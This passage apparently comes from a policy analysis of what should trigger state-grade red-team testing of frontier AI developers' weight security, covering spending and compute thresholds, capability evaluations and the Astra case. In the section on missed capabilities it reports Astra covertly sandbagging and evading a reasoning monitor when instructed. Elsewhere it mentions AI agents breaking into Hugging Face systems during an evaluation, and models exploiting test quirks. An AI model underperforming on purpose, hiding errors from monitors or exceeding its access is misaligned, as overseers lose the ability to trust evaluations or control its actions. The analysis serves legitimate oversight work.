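The FRONTIER Act defines two tiers of developer, based on revenue and spending. A large frontier developer has gross revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, which includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. A very large frontier developer has gross revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Revenue and spending are counted over the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. A developer's tier can change on the first day of any month.

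These tiers describe a company, so they can settle which developers to cover and from when, which continuous testing left open. They also suit a rule that protects research secrets. However, established developers passed $1 billion long ago, so they have already met the trigger, and regulators can't tell from their accounts when the next important model is due. A drafter who uses spending alone would have to add a schedule, such as one test a year.

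The timing matters more for newcomers. Suppose a start-up begins spending $100 million a month 18 months before it finishes its first frontier model. It reaches $1 billion at month −8. If the weights are worth stealing from month −1, the lead time is seven months, five months short of the 12 needed in the earlier example. A $200 million threshold would be reached at month −16, leaving three months to spare. The figures are invented, but they show that a threshold meant to identify giant companies may be too high to give early warning about a fast-growing one.

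The revenue condition makes this worse. A start-up with no product could spend $20 billion on research and stay outside both tiers because it had no revenue. Anthropic's test covers a developer that either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, so the same start-up would meet the financial condition. Accepting either one makes more sense for a rule about theft, because spies don't care whether a developer has customers.

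Spending has its own measurement problems. A conglomerate can argue about which salaries and buildings belong to AI, and a company that rents chips records the cost differently from one that buys them. The FRONTIER Act addresses some of this by counting costs a company has paid or incurred, however it records them. Auditors are used to such arguments, but settling them could take time that the red team needs.

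### Early and hard to dispute

A compute trigger can apply before a model exists, because engineers can calculate planned compute from a design, whereas evaluators need a working model to measure its capabilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours compute thresholds because anyone can count compute and because they allow early intervention. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that regulators can use a threshold to require audits before a run starts, without burdening smaller developers. It expected only a few companies to attempt frontier runs, once or twice a year each, which would suit a limited supply of testers.

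Compute is also hard to misreport on a large scale. An inspector can compare a developer's reported figure, such as 3×10²⁵ operations, with the chip rental, the running time and the electricity bill, all of which come partly from other companies. Most disputes would probably be about which operations to count. The EU guidelines settle many of these in advance by listing what to include, and a US drafter could copy that list.

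Even so, compute measures the resources used to train a model, not the model's capabilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker, who objects that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and calls hard-coded thresholds shortsighted.

### How fast a threshold goes out of date

A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Estimates of the rate of improvement vary widely, and the earlier figure of nearly threefold a year is within their range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put the rate at roughly two to six times a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of three to 60 times a year across several studies. The table applies these rates to a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

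| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5×10²⁵ | 40 months |
| 3 times | 1.1×10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.8×10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 60 times | 2.8×10²² | 7 months |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) works through the threefold case, which is in the middle of this range. In that case, a model that needed 10,000 advanced chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

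The range is wide partly because the quantity is hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried to estimate it directly from pairs of models with similar capabilities, and found a very wide spread. This method can easily mislead when the two models were released close together. If two equally capable models come out a month apart and the second used a fifth of the compute, simply annualizing the gain gives an improvement of 5¹², or about 244 million times, a year. A rate of 60 is therefore somewhat suspect, though it would be unwise to rule it out.

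Small developers may also benefit less from efficiency gains than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of its estimated gains (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes that help more as models get bigger. These were the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. If this is right, a small developer gets much less than a threefold improvement each year, and cheap models may fall below the threshold more slowly than the headline rates suggest. Most of the gains would go to the developers with the biggest clusters, which regulators can identify anyway.

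The falling amount of compute needed to reach a given capability is a narrower problem for state-grade testing than for most AI rules. A model that matches last year's best with a tenth of the compute may still help a terrorist, but a leading state with an equal model has little reason to steal it. The worrying case is a developer that discovers a much better training method and uses it to build the world's most capable model with 3×10²⁵ operations. Spy services would want that model's weights, but a 10²⁶ threshold would not trigger testing of the developer.

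The FRONTIER Act would handle that case badly because the Under Secretary may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but may not lower them. The bill requires a review at least every two years that takes into account advances in algorithms and hardware, which would often be a reason to lower the compute threshold. The ban on lowering thresholds protects small companies from a regulator who keeps extending the rules to more of them, but Congress would have to pass another law to cover a cheaper, equally valuable model. The European Commission can adjust its threshold in either direction and can also designate individual models below it. Anthropic recommends a yearly review and accepts that a capability threshold may eventually be necessary.

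A company-wide trigger is better at catching a new developer that trains its models efficiently. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to discover and test better algorithms, and that this sometimes involves training large models. The final training run may be small even if the experiments behind it used many chips. The EU guidelines exclude exploratory experiments from a model's compute total, but spending on them would count towards a spending tier.

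### Distilled models and compute spent at use

A developer can also get a capable model without a large training run of its own. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model answers. Distillation into a smaller model has a similar effect. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes how the smaller model keeps much of the larger model's performance without the original training cost.

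Under the EU guidelines, the compute used to train a parent model doesn't count towards models distilled from it. A developer could train a parent with 2×10²⁶ operations, keep it in-house and sell a small distilled version that took 5×10²⁴. The parent would still trigger testing if the rule covers unreleased models. But the red team might then attack only the servers that hold the parent, even though the small model may be almost as useful to a thief and sits on hundreds of less protected machines. Once any model passes the threshold, the test should cover every place where the developer keeps that model or one distilled from it.

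A training-compute threshold also misses what a model gains from using more compute when it runs. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. This doesn't change its weights, so its training compute stays the same. *Beyond Training* found no existing regime whose threshold accounts for this. The EU's Code comes closest. It lists an increase in compute at use as one reason to update a model's risk report, but only for models the Act already covers.

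*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a combined score, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute. This may track capability better, but it would lose the trigger's main advantage, which is that it can be estimated before the training run. Nobody knows at that point how much compute people will use for each answer, and after a theft the thief decides. A state with large data centres could get far more out of the same weights than a criminal group could. For a rule meant to guard against theft, it seems better to assume a well-equipped thief and lower the training threshold accordingly than to wait for data on inference compute.

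### Too many models above the line

A fixed threshold covers more models as frontier training runs grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest runs has risen about fivefold a year and has probably passed 10²⁶ operations. In 2024, the four senators described their framework as limited to models "still yet to be developed" (Office of Sen. Jack Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*).

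The EU's lower threshold has become outdated faster. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have duties under it. In their statement on the final text, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ within a few years. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, tens more models were due to pass the threshold within months and the Commission had not committed to updating it.

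Covering too many models is a nuisance when the rule only requires paperwork, but it would use up the testers if the rule required state-grade testing. RAND estimates that a top cyber power can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and even that would not be enough to test each of several hundred models. One test per developer is more realistic, because a developer's models often share the same networks and staff. Testing fifteen developers would still be a heavy load, and some of them would have no weights that a foreign state wanted.

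The EU's rules include a useful way to exempt harmless models. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold isn't among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. That works when the duty is to write a risk report, but nobody can undo an intrusion if the developer turns out to be right. A testing rule would therefore need to allow time to settle such objections before the attack.

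The Code's exemption is simpler and better suited to the risk of theft. The Code requires no security measures for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. A drafter would have to define "less capable" carefully, because a model can be worse at most tasks and still be the best at finding software flaws.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these weaknesses and propose a more limited use for them. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute should be an initial filter to identify models that need further scrutiny through notification, evaluations or risk assessments. That scrutiny then helps determine which protective measures are appropriate. They consider compute the best metric available for this first step because it correlates with capability, is known early and can be checked by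 outsiders. They advise against using compute alone to choose protective measures.

Applied to state-grade testing, this would mean that crossing a compute threshold puts the developer on a list, and a later measurement determines whether the red team attacks. An official could then ask for the training schedule, find out which buildings will hold the weights, and start the legal and clearance work. If the model turns out to be ordinary, the only wasted effort is some forms and a few meetings.

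A filter should have a lower threshold than a trigger for the attack itself, because missing an important model is worse than registering an unimportant one. With a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the example model's planned pretraining alone is more than twice the threshold, so the developer and the regulator have no reason to argue about reinforcement learning. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also suggests using evaluations to recalibrate the threshold. If models trained with 2×10²⁵ operations start to show capabilities that used to require 10²⁶, the regulator has evidence for lowering the threshold and can do so if the law allows it.

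The filter's misses are the hardest errors to correct, because nobody examines a model that never reaches the list. A developer with an exceptional algorithm might plan a training run of 8×10²⁴ operations and have no duty to report it. A spending test with no revenue condition would catch some of these developers. To catch the rest, the law would need to let an official add specific models to the list even if they fall below the threshold.

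## Using dangerous-capability evaluations as the trigger

A regulator can use a compute filter to decide which developers to watch, but not to determine whether a particular model is dangerous. Dangerous-capability evaluations provide much better evidence of that because they measure what the model can do. Leading developers already use them to decide how well to protect their weights, so a drafter would be adapting an existing practice. But evaluators can't test a model until it exists, and by then it can already be stolen.

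### From a harm to a threshold

Evaluators start by choosing a harm. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A large cyberattack could qualify. Evaluators can't stage one as a test, so they build smaller tasks that need the same skills, such as taking control of a computer through a known flaw in its browser.

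They then try to draw out the model's best performance (elicitation). A model may fail a task because it refuses to help, runs out of time or lacks the right tools, and a thief could fix all of these problems. OpenAI therefore tests at the highest settings, with the best supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It still treats the score as a lower bound, because someone may later get better performance from the same weights.

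The developer then compares the results with a threshold. OpenAI calls its thresholds "indicative" because a high score on an automated test only suggests that a model has the capability. Experts may carry out a longer study before the company decides.

The rule can require red-team testing either once evaluators have shown that a model has the capability or whenever they cannot rule it out. Suppose the threshold is 50 per cent and the model solves 44 of 100 tasks. With a sample that small, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34 to 54 per cent, and better elicitation might raise it further. The evaluators haven't shown that the model meets the threshold, but they can't rule it out, so only the second standard would require testing.

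### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's framework has two cybersecurity levels. A model is rated High if it removes a bottleneck that limits the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws.

A model is Critical if, given tools, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

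For a High model, OpenAI requires security controls that meet its own High standard, as well as safeguards against misuse before public release. OpenAI gives examples of these security controls in an appendix but warns that they are not a definitive checklist. For a Critical model, the April 2025 text contains no security standard. OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified one, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

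A legislator could borrow the Critical definition but would need to define "many" and "hardened" with numbers or examples. Otherwise, a developer whose model had broken into two well-defended systems could argue that two does not count as "many".

### Google DeepMind's mapping to RAND's levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) links its "critical capability levels" to RAND's security levels. The current version, 3.1, dates from April 2026. It recommends the following minimum security for any developer whose model reaches one of these levels:

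| Capability | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Help attackers with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected severe harm | SL2+ |
| Cyberattack | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add to the expected severe harm | SL2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result | SL2+ |
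| Acceleration of AI research | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate | SL3 |
| Automation of AI research | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost | SL4 |

Google DeepMind created SL2+ by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. Earlier versions of its framework recommended plain SL2 for misuse, as a member of the research organisation GovAI notes in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The extra measures may include red-teaming that imitates advanced persistent threat groups, which are skilled, patient hacking teams often backed by states. This is the closest the framework comes to a state-grade test, but it is an example, not a requirement.

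The cyber row is the surprising one, because Google DeepMind recommends only SL2+ even though it accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks. It argues that automated defence and social adaptation would limit the damage from a theft, and that stronger security would slow innovation. That argument is reasonable if defenders get the model at about the same time as the thief. It is weaker for an unreleased model, because a state that steals the weights could spend weeks finding flaws before most defenders have access.

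As with plain SL2, a state-grade test at the cyber level would reveal little unless the drafter also required stronger defences. The framework calls for SL3 or SL4 only for AI research capabilities, and it never calls for SL5.

### Astra: 27 days from finding to release

The best public example of a high cyber threshold in use is OpenAI's Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. The case begins with an accident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents taking a cyber evaluation at OpenAI broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it strengthened its research environments.

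On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the evidence came from evaluations over the previous few days, and the company had reached its conclusion the night before. It began to add encryption and other protection for the weights, isolate test environments and restrict network access. It also paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the stricter requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay in Astra's release.

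Much of that work was still on hold eleven days later. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was moving tasks one by one into more secure environments, starting with safety research. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run also remained on hold. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place.

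On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, when its *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as the company's first Critical model in cybersecurity. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group. It had confirmed the level 25 days after the first announcement and two days before the release.

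The capability finding caused only part of the delay. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause after the Hugging Face incident had already delayed Astra, and that the company then took extra time on safety. Some of the new security was therefore a response to an accident, and the evaluation alone might have led to less of it.

#### The evidence

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test built from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws had been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

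OpenAI's own experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but gave no ideas or directions. Astra broke out of the browser's protective sandbox after 29 hours. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

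The security company Irregular got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI weighed all this and chose the higher level, which seems right. A less cautious company could have used Irregular's results to argue for the lower one.

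#### Who attacked the defences?

Several outside organisations tested Astra before release, and all of them examined the model or its safeguards. Irregular measured its cyber skills, and the non-profit SecureBio tested its biological knowledge and safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute studied whether observers could monitor its reasoning. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the model's safeguards.

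No public source appears to report that an outside team attacked the systems holding Astra's weights during those 27 days. OpenAI did red-team its own research environments and uses automated attacks to test the boundaries between its networks. The system card also lists controls against theft of the weights, including limits on outgoing data and a programme to detect disloyal insiders. OpenAI may have had a good reason to keep an outside test secret, but the public can't assume that one took place.

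### The weights come first

OpenAI acted quickly, but it was protecting a model that already existed. The measures it added included encrypting Astra's checkpoints, which suggests that earlier checkpoints had weaker protection.

Suppose a law had required a state-grade test as soon as OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. If the red team had held standing permission and each stage had taken as long as in the earlier worked example, the team would have attacked from 7 August to early November, finishing about nine weeks after the release date. Repairs would have lasted until early May 2027 and the retest until early June. If the testers had needed two months to get permission, the retest would have ended in August 2027.

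Delaying the release until June would have kept criminals from using Astra through OpenAI's website, but the weights would have stayed on the company's servers for those ten months, where they could still have been stolen.

Google DeepMind's formal assessment has the same weakness. The company must carry it out before a new frontier model's first external deployment, but staff may start using the model before then. A drafter who wants an earlier result can lower the threshold, test the model during training, or predict the result from earlier models.

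### Thresholds below the danger level

A warning threshold is a score that evaluators expect a model to reach well before it becomes dangerous. Google DeepMind calls its version an alert threshold and designs it to fire when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. In 2026 it also introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. So far it has set one for weapons of mass destruction and one for a model's ability to evade oversight, but none for cyberattack.

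The right warning threshold depends on how fast models improve and how long the repairs take:

> warning threshold = danger level − monthly gain × (months needed + months between tests)

The interval between tests matters because a model could cross the warning threshold the day after an evaluation. Suppose a score of 60 per cent marks the danger level, scores rise by three percentage points a month, evaluators test every two months, and testing and repair take 12 months. The warning threshold is then 60 − 3 × 14 = 18 per cent.

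This works only if progress is fairly steady, and progress from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra was not. In an internal test with 22 challenges based on the kind of software OpenAI uses itself, GPT-5.6 Sol solved one and Astra solved ten, a jump from 5 to 45 per cent in one generation. With the invented threshold of 18 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol would not have set off the trigger, and Astra would have done so only 15 points below the danger level. At three points a month, that leaves five months instead of 12.

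OpenAI's High level gives a rough idea of the real lead time. In February 2026 the company deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and by early August it could not rule out Critical. If High had triggered a state-grade test, the drafter would have gained about six months. In the worked example, the red team would have finished in July, too late for most repairs. With standing permission, it would have finished in May, leaving the developer three months for the quickest repairs. That is far better than starting in August, but still too short for repairs that involve construction.

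A low threshold also stops being informative once frontier models routinely pass it. OpenAI classed GPT-5.6 Sol as High and does the same with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models released after Astra. A drafter can therefore use High to decide when state-grade testing of a developer should start, but needs something else to decide when the next test is due.

Google's experience shows that an alert can come before a model reaches the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. One case doesn't show how many months separate the two. After an alert, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response, which may include changing the alert threshold if the model is still far from that level. This is a sensible way to handle a false alarm, but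 a law shouldn't let the developer change the threshold alone.

### Tests during training

Evaluators can also test checkpoints while training continues. OpenAI's framework lets the company select a checkpoint for testing if its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release. Google DeepMind assesses checkpoints after a round of later-stage training to see whether the model has gained meaningful new abilities, and may add a shorter version of its early-warning tests. Neither company specifies a numerical threshold for how large a gain must be to count.

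Evaluators can't test a checkpoint before the training run begins, so the length of the run limits the lead time. In the 150-day run described under training compute, pretraining ended on day 35. Even if evaluators had found a dangerous capability that day, the developer would have had less than four months before the model was finished. The evaluators would probably have found it later, because the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to carry out long tasks with tools had only just begun.

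For the same reason, a low score halfway through training is poor evidence of safety. The checkpoint may contain a lot of information about software flaws but not yet be able to work through an attack step by step. A thief with enough chips could complete the training. Evaluators could partly correct for this by training the checkpoint a little further before testing it, though this would take time and computing power. There is little public evidence on how well a checkpoint's score predicts the finished model's score.

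A developer can still pause training after testing a checkpoint, which it can't do after testing the finished model. A pause delays the point at which the model becomes fully worth stealing, so it creates lead time that the rule otherwise lacks. OpenAI did something similar when it held back its larger reinforcement-learning runs for future versions of Astra until their training environment was more secure. The company wrote that its new security work had caused great cost and delay to its research. Its pauses lasted weeks, though, and a state-grade test with repairs could take a year. Pausing also doesn't protect existing checkpoints, which need to be secure from the moment the developer saves them.

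### Forecasts from earlier models

Before training starts, evaluators can only forecast a model's capabilities. If they can predict from earlier models and planned compute that the next model will probably be dangerous, a red team could begin work when the developer orders the chips. In the worked example, this was the only starting point that was early enough.

Both companies have included forecasting in their plans. OpenAI intends to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. In an earlier version of its framework, Google DeepMind aimed to assess before and during training, where appropriate, how likely dangerous capabilities were.

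Forecasting has had mixed results so far. It worked as it should in biology, where OpenAI set out in June 2025, as its models approached the High level, how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding tests and adding security controls. OpenAI was less prepared in cybersecurity. It had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August 2026, after the Astra finding, it was still describing how the framework would evolve. Many Astra workloads were on hold because their environments did not meet the new requirements. With a confident forecast in the spring, OpenAI could have moved some of those workloads earlier.

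Sudden jumps in capability make forecasting hard. An analyst who knew only that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved one of 22 challenges would have had little reason to predict that Astra would solve ten. A forecast should therefore be a probability, and the rule should specify how high it must be to trigger a test. If the threshold were a 20 per cent chance of dangerous capability, a well-calibrated forecaster would expect two of every ten models at exactly that level to turn out dangerous.

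By RAND's estimates, ten tests a year would be manageable at OC4 but probably not at OC5. The eight tests of harmless models would still have some value, because the faults they exposed would probably matter for the developer's next model.

### False alarms

The "cannot rule out" standard will produce false alarms by design, and how many it produces depends partly on technical details of scoring. In one biology test, OpenAI's threshold was 80 per cent, the score that experts reached by consensus. Astra scored 63 per cent, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 per cent. A law that sets a threshold score therefore also has to specify how to count refusals.

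Mistakes in the test can also raise a score. OpenAI's experts noticed that Astra's first successful browser attack was against a copy with some of its protections switched off. If they had accepted that result, Astra might have received credit for defeating those protections.

For most purposes, a false alarm leads to some extra testing or a few weeks' delay. A needless state-grade test is far more burdensome, so it makes sense to require a quick expert check of the evaluation before the attack begins, as long as the check has a deadline. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a confirmed finding, and testers could use a similar period to obtain clearances and agree on what they may attack.

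### Missed capabilities

A missed capability is worse for a rule meant to guard against theft, because the security test never takes place. Evaluators usually miss a capability because they don't elicit it well enough. Google DeepMind notes that other actors may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing them. A state that has stolen the weights could spend months on further training and better tools, while evaluators often have to finish before a release date.

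A newer worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85 to 69 per cent. If a rule had set its threshold at 80 per cent, that drop would have changed the result from positive to negative.

When OpenAI also told Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they show that it can sandbag covertly, not that it tends to. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers deliberate underperformance in its biological and chemical assessment.

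This makes low scores harder to trust as models improve. A high score is more reliable because a model can't fake a working attack on a real browser. A drafter could therefore let a high score trigger the test on its own, but never let a low score cancel a test that another trigger has required.

### Contaminated and worn-out benchmarks

A benchmark is contaminated if its problems or their answers were in a model's training data. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given. It then recalled a different published flaw, used that one to take control and got full marks. Exploiting a known flaw still takes skill, but it doesn't show that the model can find a new one. Recent or unpublished problems help avoid contamination, and OpenAI's replacement test used only flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. That test won't be fair for later models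 trained on newer data.

Evaluators can also give the answer away by accident. In one biology test, models had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were correct. Some interim checkpoints inferred from the name of a setting in the test software that only one was. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly for this reason.

Other tests become too easy. OpenAI has dropped two of the evaluations it used to identify High cyber capability, because the latest models score too well for the results to distinguish between them. A legal threshold tied to either test would now apply to almost every frontier model. Legislators would do better to define the capability in the statute and let evaluators replace the tasks. They should also require evaluators to run the old and new versions side by side for a while, so that nobody can hide a change in the threshold.

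### The developer's interest in the result

A developer has commercial reasons to prefer a late or low evaluation result. A finding of Critical capability can delay a release, interrupt research and, under the rule considered here, trigger state-grade security testing of the company. The developer can influence the result without lying, for example by testing an early checkpoint, putting little effort into elicitation, or asking for more research when the evidence points to Critical capability.

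At OpenAI, a group of company leaders reviews the evaluations and makes a recommendation, which management can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion, but those experts don't make the decision. The GovAI commentary finds a similar problem at Google DeepMind, whose framework doesn't explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

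*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many avoided committing to major steps, such as pausing development, by using phrases like "may consider". The scores cover only what the companies have written, and their practice may be better or worse.

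Some frameworks also let a developer relax its standards because of a competitor. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, but it must say so publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what others apply to similar models. This is partly reasonable, since a spy can steal from the least protected company. But if every developer reasons this way, the least protected company sets the standard for all of them, and Stelling and colleagues warn of this kind of collective decline.

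OpenAI handled Astra better than one would expect given this incentive. It published an unwelcome finding within a day and delayed a flagship product. But it didn't have to do either, and it decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough, using a report it has released only in summary.

A rule can remove some of this freedom by fixing the test dates in advance, for instance at the end of pretraining and before the first internal use, and by letting an outside body choose the tasks. It should also specify what happens when a result is late. If a missing result counts as "cannot rule out", the developer gains nothing by delaying it.

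## Using automation of AI research as the trigger

Google DeepMind reserves its highest security recommendation, SL4, for models that can replace its AI research teams. A drafter who wants to save scarce testers for the most valuable weights might therefore make AI research automation the trigger. The main difficulty is deciding when it has happened, because automation spreads gradually within a developer, the developer holds nearly all the data, and the model doing the work is already deployed internally.

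### What a research model gives a thief

Most stolen weights lose value as newer models overtake them. A model that can do AI research may stay valuable for longer, because the thief can use it to find better training methods and build a successor. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, expects developers' internal weights and research advances to become more valuable to intelligence services as companies automate their research.

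A thief needs a lot of chips to benefit fully from a stolen model. A criminal group with a few servers could ask the model for ideas but couldn't train a large successor. A leading state could run thousands of copies and test the ideas they produce in its own data centres. The attackers with the most to gain are therefore the hardest to keep out, which is the best argument for using state-grade testers here.

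Intruders have other targets besides the weights. An AI agent that does research needs access to the developer's code, experiment results and training methods, so an intruder who reaches its working environment may find research secrets there. The intruder could also secretly run a foreign research project on the developer's chips without taking the weights. A red team should try to steal the weights, steal research secrets and run unauthorized research on the chips.

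Some AI safety researchers argue in online discussions that developers need SL5 once AI research speeds up tenfold. They would protect the weights first, and soon afterwards the research secrets and the internal systems that someone could misuse. At ten times the normal speed, a one-month head start equals ten months of ordinary research, so even a brief theft would matter. Critics reply that nobody can keep a file that is used daily safe for two years if stealing it is a leading state's top priority, and that no company would accept the isolation SL5 demands. They would rather prepare for the consequences of a theft. If the critics are right, a red team at OC5 will nearly always get in, and the developer should use the team's report to close the easiest routes rather than hope to pass the test.

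Automated research also creates dangers other than theft. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the main worry behind an earlier research threshold was AI systems sabotaging the company from within. A drafter who borrows a company's threshold should check which danger the company meant it to address.

### The companies' thresholds

| Developer and level | What the AI can do | Security attached |
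|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | "roughly in line with RAND SL4" |
| OpenAI, High | Help as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting every researcher, compared with 2024 | OpenAI's own High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | Outperform human research scientists, or deliver a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | None yet; development halts until OpenAI specifies one |
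| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate | SL3 |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost | SL4 |

None of these thresholds triggers SL5 or a state-grade test. Anthropic's SL4 figure is a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic gives the same figure for models that could substitute for the world's leading biological weapons experts, but only the research threshold explicitly covers attackers backed by top-tier states.

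#### Anthropic: double the pace

A model meets Anthropic's threshold if it can replace the research staff at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. A model also meets it if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the previous rate, with automation a plausible main cause and the trend pointing to further acceleration. The baseline is the fastest progress over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the research.

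In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that "the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities" has to double, rather than "the productivity of researchers". Readers had pointed out that the previous wording could mean either. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

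A further change in July addressed a harder case, in which AI tools make research much faster but other sources of progress shrink enough that the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the policy is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. Anthropic acknowledges in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

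That exclusion makes sense for Anthropic's purpose but would be a mistake in a rule against theft. If AI researchers made up for a shortage of new chips, the developer's overall pace would look normal, but a state that stole the model would still gain an excellent research workforce. The rule should depend on how much the model would speed up a thief's programme, even if the developer's own progress has levelled off.

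#### OpenAI: five times the pace

OpenAI's Critical level has a leading and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", for which OpenAI gives no test. The lagging indicator is faster progress that lasts "for several months". OpenAI's example is taking just four weeks to make an improvement like the one from its o1 model to its o3 model.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this comes far too late. If "several months" means six, a developer working at five times its 2024 speed would make 30 months' worth of progress before the lagging indicator was met. The essay rounds this to about three years, and its author expects a developer that reached five times the old speed to reach ten or twenty times soon after. It also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generation of progress or say how to tell when two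 steps are equivalent. In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI used an outside evaluator for biology and cybersecurity but not for self-improvement.

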